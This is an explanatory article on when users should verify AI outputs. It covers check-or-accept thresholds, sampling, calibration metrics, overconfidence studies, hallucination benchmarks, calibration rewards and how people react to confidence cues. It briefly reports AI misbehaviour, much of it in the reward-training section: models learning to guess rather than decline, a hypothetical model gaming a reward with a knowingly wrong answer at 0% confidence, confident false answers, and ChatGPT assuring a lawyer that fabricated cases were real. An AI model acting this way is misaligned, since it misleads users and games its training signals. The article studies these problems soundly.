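A person reading through a draft can stop at any point, so they often have to decide how long to check. Lijo (2026) models this in *Counting the Bandages* with an example in which an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if found, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Applied minute by minute, the rule above means that another minute of reading is worthwhile as long as the chance of an undiscovered error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

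The reader should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI model therefore saves the reader time but does not make the finished work more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile. This result depends on Lijo's assumption that each minute of reading finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. Under other assumptions he tried, the share of missed errors changes as the model improves.

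Lijo's model also gives a reason to err on the side of distrust. A reader who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per draft, including the time lost to missed errors, while one who thinks it ten times less reliable loses about 7. He tested overtrust on an AI reviewer that could look up nine figures in a financial brief. When he told it that 3% of drafts had errors when the true rate was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The reviewer was a single AI model with the penalties written into its prompt, so people may behave differently.

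### Long answers and samples

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a report makes 40 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. How much this matters depends on how the losses arise. If each wrong claim causes a separate £1,000 loss, the user can apply the rule claim by claim, and 98% is just above the threshold. If a single wrong claim ruins the whole report and loses £1,000, *p* is 45% for the report as a whole. A £200 review that corrected 90% of flawed reports would then prevent an average loss of about £500.

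When an AI agent carries out a task in steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when a user should check the agent's work. Frequent checks take time, but a user who checks late may have to search many steps for the first error and have the agent redo the rest. In a study with 48 people and simulated agents, the calculated checkpoints cut completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The calculation assumes users notice every error they look at, but in the team's earlier study of eight people using real agents, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

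Where checking everything is impractical, a random sample can give an upper limit for the error rate, as the letting agent's 30 leases did. If 60 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. The rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* cases contain no errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to researchers who find no side effects in a drug trial. In the original £20 example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 2.2%, and it would take about 134 checks without an error to show that the rate was that low.

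A checker who misses some errors needs a larger sample. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates how many records of AI test runs someone must review to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. A perfect reviewer needs 59 clean records, one who catches 80% of flaws needs about 75, and one who catches half needs about 120.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but errors often cluster. A model that misreads one table may get every figure from it wrong, and a sample that misses the table will show none of those errors. Lijo's AI drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If errors were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 2.1%. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and if errors depended entirely on the filings, the limit would be about 14%. Auditors can reduce this problem by drawing their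 sample from as many sources as possible.

Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, however important the claim is. Suppose a medical summary makes 400 claims, two of which are drug doses. A random sample of 60 claims has a 72% chance of missing both doses. The reader should check both doses and sample the rest.

### What changes the numbers

*L* is the loss that remains after people have undone what they can. If a wrong hotel booking costs £50 to cancel, the threshold for the £20 check falls to about 56%. Making an action reversible, for instance by backing up a database before a model edits it, can take less work than checking the answer it relies on.

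The person who decides whether to check an answer may not bear the full loss from a mistake. If an employee bears only £100 of the £1,000 loss, their threshold is about 78%, and they will accept a 90% answer that their employer would want checked. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that this mismatch can lower the quality of work even if every worker is rational and knows how reliable the AI is. In their model, tiny differences in checking skill can make a worker switch abruptly between checking and not checking. A more capable AI can also make results worse, because people who are poor at checking hand over work they used to do themselves. One remedy they consider is to reward checking directly where the employer can observe it.

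Expertise affects both *c* and *s*. An accountant may need two minutes to spot a wrong tax deduction that a layperson would miss after an hour. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician who read chest X-rays with AI help, and estimate that this person caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. With *s* at 9%, the threshold in the £20 example falls to about 78%. It falls because the check catches so few errors, not because the answers are safer, so the user would do better to find a better check or ask someone more skilled.

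Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of *p* with repeated use, starting from prior counts of successes and failures and adding each new result. Someone who starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then makes 60 checks without finding an error, arrives at a best estimate of 61/62, or 98.4%. This is above the £20 threshold, but the same 60 checks are also consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%. Because overtrust is worse than undertrust in Lijo's model, there is a case for using this more cautious limit when the stakes are high.

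Early checks are worth more than the rule suggests, because they also inform later decisions. In the games in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), AI agents checked a partner with a clean record far less than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. Someone who stops checking altogether, however, won't notice if the model gets worse. Kiyani and colleagues address this by sending a small random share of high-scoring answers to the expensive check anyway.

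### Claims that nothing can settle yet

No quotation or test can show today whether a new restaurant will survive for three years, or which of two good candidates would make the better manager. For claims like these, *s* is close to zero, so the user should look for other kinds of support.

A forecast should come with a probability, a date and a clear description of what would count as its coming true, so that people can score it later. They can then ask for the forecaster's record. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. ForecastBench keeps such records for AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, whose title gives the main result. (Superforecasters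 are people with exceptional forecasting records.) Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, had disputed similar claims earlier that year in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, citing scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on questions from prediction markets.

When people already bet on a question, the market price is an easy check on a model's forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market prices they had been given. If a model's forecast is far from the price, the user should ask what information supports the forecast that the price doesn't already reflect.

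Parts of a forecast may also be checkable now. *ForeSci* (2026) grades AI judgements about the future of research, looking for stated premises, a comparison with the closest alternative, and a concrete condition that would change the decision. If a model recommends a five-year lease because few shops in the area are empty, the user can count the empty shops.

For matters of judgement, users can test whether the advice is stable. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes four tests for a choice between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The user (1) repeats the question, (2) rewords it or swaps the options, (3) narrows it, for example to engineering students, and (4) broadens it or moves to a related case, such as high-school students. Advice that changes under the first two tests has no support even for the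 original question. If it changes only when the question is narrowed, it depends on details that the user should supply.

Vardi and Sedoc ran these tests on 100 questions without a verifiable answer. For all seven models, people agreed with each other more on questions where the model's advice was more stable, and the link was statistically significant for six. Stability also provided information that the models' stated confidence did not. But a model can give the same bad advice every time, and people can agree on a mistake, so these tests are better at detecting weak advice than at confirming good advice.

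### Whether anyone can know the numbers

The rule is hard to apply because users rarely know *p* or *s*. Even in medicine, where threshold calculations date from the 1970s, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that measuring *s* takes about 100 confirmed flaws, which means reading about 1,000 records if one in ten is flawed. Its automatic scanners caught from 17% to 93% of flaws, depending on the AI model and the type of flaw.

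*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends testing an AI evaluator on samples whose quality is already known, which gives rough estimates of *s* and *f*. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate of *s* may be too high.

Rough limits are often enough, though. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* explains that a doctor with a threshold needs only to judge whether the probability of disease is above it. Suppose the user in the original £20 example knows only that the check catches at least half of all errors. The threshold must then be between 96% and 98%. The user should check if *p* is clearly below 96% and accept if it is clearly above 98%. In between, a wrong decision costs little. At 97%, for example, the user loses at most £10 on average.

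When the stakes are very low or very high, users can also decide whether to check without a precise estimate of *p*. A £20 check on a film recommendation that could waste £15 is not worth making, however unreliable the model is. If a mistake would cost £10 million, a £20 check that catches most errors is worth making at any value of *p* that a user could realistically establish.

The decision is difficult when both the stakes and the cost of checking are high. Suppose a £50,000 review would catch 90% of the errors that could cause a £10 million loss. The user should pay for the review only if *p* is below about 99.4%, so it is worth buying at 99% but not at 99.9%. It would take about 540 checks with no errors found to show that the error rate was low enough to skip the review, at a cost of £27 million if each check were a full review. A free estimate of *p* with each answer would avoid that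 cost, provided that it was accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

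## How far stated confidence tracks accuracy

A user can easily get an estimate of *p* for every answer by asking the language model how likely the answer is to be right. For the £50,000 review, the estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Measured errors are far larger than that, and they are largest on hard questions. But an estimate can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern, like those of the clock that runs ten minutes fast, or if it at least tends to be higher for good answers than for bad ones.

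### Ways to get a confidence from a model

The easiest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number between 0 and 100%. The model produces this number by predicting tokens, like the rest of its output, not by counting past successes. The number can still be informative about accuracy if, for example, training has linked questions about minor officials' birthdays with lower numbers.

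Users can also judge stated confidence from wording such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". To score such words, researchers have to turn them into numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had models choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". They spaced the phrases evenly from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counted as 67%. The even spacing is a convention, and models and readers may not use the phrases that way.

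Developers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of its own statement. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities the model computed for "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a longer answer, the developer can average the probabilities of its tokens, or show the model the answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Averaging works badly for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer are very probable whether or not the answer is right. Most chat interfaces don't display token probabilities, so this approach is mainly for developers.

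The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the replies can differ. If eight replies out of ten give the same date for a battle, the agreement is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes some of its errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which required consistent success across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. A model that was right 97% of the time and erred at random would be right four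 times in a row about 89% of the time, so many of these errors look like slips that another try would reveal. Repetition does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time, such as stating a popular myth from its training text.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence for each.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
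|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 6 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

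ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |share rightₘ − average confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. In the table, the five answers at 90% were all right, a gap of 0.10. Of the five at 70%, only two were right, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is therefore half of 0.10 plus half of 0.30, or 0.20.

The Brier score, which is also used for forecasts, doesn't require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared errors in the last column add up to 1.70 over ten answers, so the score is 0.17. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE.

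A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The model got seven out of ten answers right, so stating 70% every time would have given it an ECE of zero but no discrimination. Its Brier score would have worsened from 0.17 to 0.21, because that score also measures discrimination.

To measure discrimination alone, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The seven right answers and three wrong ones in the table make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and the other six are ties, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86.

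Someone who knew how often this model was right at each confidence level could correct its numbers by reading 90% as 100% and 70% as 40%. The ECE would then be zero and the Brier score 0.12. Relabelling cannot fix poor discrimination, because it doesn't separate the right answers in a group from the wrong ones. Ten answers are far too few to establish those rates. ECE is also unreliable in small samples. Five answers can be 80% or 100% right but never 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap between confidence and accuracy.

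### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions included trivia, school science, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law school entrance test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time. A gap of about this size led the user in the £20 example to skip a worthwhile check.

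The average hides errors in both directions. Most of the models were overconfident on the logic problems, where they were right 58.6% of the time, and underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. They were also overconfident when judging answers that someone else had supplied, about half of which were deliberately false. Psychologists have known about this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. It can occur without vanity. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will fall less than accuracy does as questions get harder, and rise less as they get easier. The table of ten answers shows the same pattern.

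Michael and colleagues built the LifeEval test to vary difficulty without changing the subject. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability for any guess. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, but any model could in principle be perfectly calibrated.

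When the guess had to be within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through problems in writing, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence against a true probability of 54.2%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. The six chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%, with an ECE of 0.150. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point of added difficulty, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the rise was about a twentieth of a point.

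LifeEval probably overstates how well the reasoning models' confidence tracks their accuracy. Each question includes how close the guess must be, so a model can work out that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within twenty. But a model can't work out from a question about an obscure court ruling how much its training text contained about that ruling.

### The same answer from the user

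A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked six open-weight models how confident they were in a given option. They varied only whether the option appeared in the assistant's turn of the conversation, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's turn.

The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On average, confidence was higher by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages, and 27 points for verbal ratings. Calibration was also worse, with expected calibration error higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The confidence difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model but less than 2 in the larger Llama 3.1 model.

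Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend pasting the model's answer back as if the user had written it, then asking for a confidence. Anyone can do this in a new chat. It may help less in practice than in the experiment, where the models had to rate all four options for each question. Three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration. A user normally asks about the model's best answer, which is right much more often than one time in four. The method is still worth trying for someone who mainly worries about overconfidence.

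In the same experiments, the researchers traced much of the problem to the later stage of training, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant. They used token probabilities to compare each assistant with the base model it was built from. On average, the later training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also the ECE by 0.13. The chat format added nearly 0.03. The smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. One explanation from earlier research is that the programs that score answers during this stage tend to prefer confident answers, whether or not they are right.

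### Answering or declining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark for this coarser kind of confidence. The company, which compares AI models, asks them factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and classes each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right:

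hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It is easily confused with the share of the model's answers that are false. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 70%. Of the other 32 questions, it answered about 22 wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10. So it gave about 90 full answers, and roughly one in four of them was false.

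These are close to the real figures for Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that held the accuracy record on this version of the test at the start of November 2026. It got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 22% wrong.

Later that month Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had one of 55%. At an accuracy of 68%, a hallucination rate of 59% would mean that about 19% of all replies were wrong, or more than one in five if replies that declined to answer are excluded. On this test, the most accurate models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

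Google's models decline far more often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, leaving more than a third unanswered or only partly answered. About one in 14 of its full answers was false, compared with one in four for Claude Fable 5.1.

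Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the more useful model only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to look up later, but is unlikely for someone checking drug interactions.

Developers can make a model answer more or fewer questions without making it any better at identifying which ones it can answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor on the original version of the test. The newer model answered more questions. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. Anthropic reports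 a similar change in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis recorded that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at one point had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%. The test's questions are also harder than those most people ask. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed questions that models had largely mastered, which lowered most scores. An ordinary user who asks about well-documented facts should get false answers much less often than one time in four.

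### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours guessing. Stated confidence also doesn't affect the score, so a model that always states 100% is not penalised for it.

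In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions had no clear answer in the text. After training with right-or-wrong rewards, the model got 63% of answers right, but its stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores.

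### Rewards that include the confidence

Their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of *q*:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0.

Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states 1, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.40. In general, an answer with a chance *p* of being right earns on average

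*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. That reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some rewards lack that second property. Some earlier methods reward calibration alone. Xu and colleagues used the Brier score, while Stangel and colleagues' method, Rewarding Doubt, used a capped logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily. Damani and colleagues object that a model could then receive a perfect reward by giving an answer it can tell is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness does not always solve this. If RLCR used an uncapped logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average,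 while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would receive 0. The squared error avoids the problem because it can never exceed 1.

RLCR worked well on the questions the model had trained on, but less well on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The right-hand columns show the averages across those six sets.

| Training | Right, trained task | ECE | AUROC | Right, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
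|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the trained task, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank from 37 points to 3, while accuracy fell by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks the gap was still 21 points, which is less than half the gap after right-or-wrong training but far too large for a user who needs to tell 95% from 98%. RLCR's AUROC was almost the same on unfamiliar tasks as on the trained one, so answers with higher confidence were still more likely to be right, even though the confidence numbers were off.

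Training on mathematics gave similar results. The ECE on mathematical problems fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it was 0.25 on other subjects. The researchers also tried giving the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before the reinforcement learning. This lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.18 but reduced accuracy on them from 51% to 44%. They suspect the extra step made the model lose some of what it had learned before.

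Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less. When Damani and colleagues had the conventionally trained model analyze its doubts in writing before stating its confidence, its ECE on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model scored 0.09 even without such an analysis. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a second one to predict when it is right. This gave an ECE of 0.07 on the trained task, and on mathematics the second model separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). But this requires running two models, and on other tasks the second model was slightly worse calibrated than RLCR and clearly worse at separating right from wrong answers.

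These results come from one small model, and larger ones may generalise better. Still, they show why a developer's claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the kinds of questions the claim covers. For a lawyer whose work looks nothing like the training questions, the right-hand columns are the relevant ones.

### Testing a model's confidence on one's own tasks

Anyone with a few hundred questions from their own work whose answers are known can test how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on that work. The letting agent, for example, could use old leases whose notice periods colleagues have already confirmed.

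1. Collect questions at random from real work, including the awkward ones. A set of easy questions will make the model look underconfident or perfectly safe.
2. Write one prompt that asks for the answer and a probability, and use it unchanged with the same version of the model. Asking for words in place of a percentage, or presenting the answer as the user's, can shift the confidence by tens of points.
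3. Mark the answers without looking at the stated confidence, so that a firm 99% doesn't sway a borderline decision.
4. Group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. Compare the Brier score with what the model would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time. If it is no better, the stated numbers are no improvement on a single figure for all answers.
5. From then on, use the measured share for each group in place of the stated number, and confirm it on a fresh batch before relying on it.

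Suppose the agent runs this on 300 leases and the model gets 285 right, or 95%. In the £20 example, checking was worthwhile when accuracy was below about 97.8%, so without confidence figures the agent should check every lease. Now suppose 200 of the answers had a stated confidence of 99% and were all right, and the 15 errors were among the 100 answers with lower figures. By the rule of three, the error rate in the top group is probably below 1.5%, which is low enough to accept those answers unchecked. The agent then checks only the lower group and saves £4,000 on every 300 leases. The saving would be the same if the model had labelled the top group 80% instead of 99%.

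Measuring accuracy among answers grouped by stated confidence requires fairly large groups. If 92 of 100 answers in a group are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Merging groups helps, and three are often enough: accept, check, and discard. If the model states 95% confidence for nearly every answer, no grouping will help, but the agent could try using agreement across repeated samples as the score instead.

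The agent can test a model's confidence without knowing the right answers by asking the same question several times in separate chats and comparing the confidence given for each different answer. If a model gives a notice period of two months at 80% in one chat and three months at 70% in another, the two figures add up to 150%, although at most one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues found such contradictions even after RLCR training, mostly on unfamiliar tasks. A model that often produces them is overconfident, whatever the correct notice periods are, though passing the test proves little, as with agreement.

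Measured figures go out of date when the developer changes the model or when the work changes, for instance if the agent starts handling commercial leases. Checking a small random share of the accepted answers, as Kiyani and colleagues do, will show when that has happened. Ruling out a rare, very costly error still takes many checked answers. To skip the £50,000 review based on a stated confidence of 99.9%, a user would need about 540 answers at that confidence level, all checked and found correct.

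## How people respond to a model's confidence

The letting agent could replace the model's stated confidence with measured accuracy, but most people who use a chatbot have no accuracy figures. They read the answer, notice how sure it sounds and decide whether to act on it. Even when the model's confidence is accurate, it helps them only if it leads them to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones, so researchers have to test readers as well as models.

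### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, either multiple-choice questions from MMLU or short trivia questions, along with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers took the models' confidence from token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

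The *calibration gap* is the difference between the models' calibration error and the readers', and the *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUROC scores. The models scored an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

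In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations varied in length. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. But they also trusted answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones; their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

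Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities. Both gaps narrowed, so readers can use verbal cues that accurately reflect the model's confidence. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little without a better source. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

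Nobody in the study used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so the results cannot show how people would adapt to one. The researchers also chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers' overconfidence would probably have been smaller on easier questions.

### Confident wrong advice and hesitant right advice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. The label fitted the advice for eight puzzles, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was reversed for seven and moderate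 for the other five.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with fitting labels and by 2 points after advice with reversed labels. The researchers measured two kinds of mistake behind this difference.

- *Automation bias* compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice sounded highly confident and 0.14 when it sounded only slightly confident.
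- *Conservatism bias* compares how often people stayed wrong despite right advice with how often they corrected themselves. The ratio was 0.53 for highly confident advice and 5.96 for slightly confident advice. A ratio above 1 means that most people kept their wrong answer.

Correct advice marked low-confidence therefore did at least as much damage as wrong advice marked high-confidence. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels didn't fit. A simpler explanation is that they followed the labels. When the labels are reversed, wrong advice is always marked high-confidence, so the study's figures for "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" automation bias are identical.

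All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from particular puzzles. Because every piece of advice had a label, the study cannot show whether labels are better than no labels.

The results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI sound more confident than it was could improve people's decisions. The two studies probably tested different things. If a system raises its confidence from 70% to 90% for a right answer and from 55% to 65% for a wrong one, its calibration may get worse. But the right answer still has the higher figure, and the wider gap may be easier for people to act on. Fregosi and colleagues' reversed labels gave the wrong answers the higher confidence, so high confidence was no longer a sign of a right answer.

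### Confidence cues that replace checking

A single label cannot show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays on 192 US adults, nearly all with degrees and none working in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on four of them. They could open links in the answer or use a search panel. One group saw no uncertainty marks, and the other three saw one of these displays:

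- a bar with one figure for the whole output;
- a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure (relation-level marks);
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model's token probabilities were lower (token-level marks).

Shading individual doubtful words in the AI's answers raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who judged them all correctly would have agreed with only 50%. The shading may have made the unshaded words seem reliable.

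Relation-level marks did not change agreement, but they reduced checking. Participants who saw the marks opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without marks. They also more often reported relying on the AI. The researchers think that the diagram felt like a check, so people saw less need for an outside one. But the figures in the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so they were no more independent than ChatGPT's assurance to the lawyer that its cases were real.

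This kind of substitution is harmful if people stop checking answers that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors. Someone who checks 56 answers at random will miss about five errors, and someone who checks 32 at random will miss about seven. To do as well with 32 checks, the second person would have to check about 5.6 of the ten wrong answers, which requires a cue to which answers are likely to be wrong. The diagram gave people some help with this. Those who saw it searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, so many of the searches they skipped were probably unnecessary.

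None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. Fregosi and colleagues found a 20-point gain, perhaps because they could script labels that fitted the answers, while Villavicencio and colleagues used a real model's uncorrected estimates, which are often too confident. Villavicencio and colleagues' displays also differed in layout and in how the model produced the figures, so the level of detail may not have caused the effects alone.

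### The same words in different languages

Phrases such as "I think" are ordinary politeness in some languages and a sign of real doubt in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's reply to each, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up.

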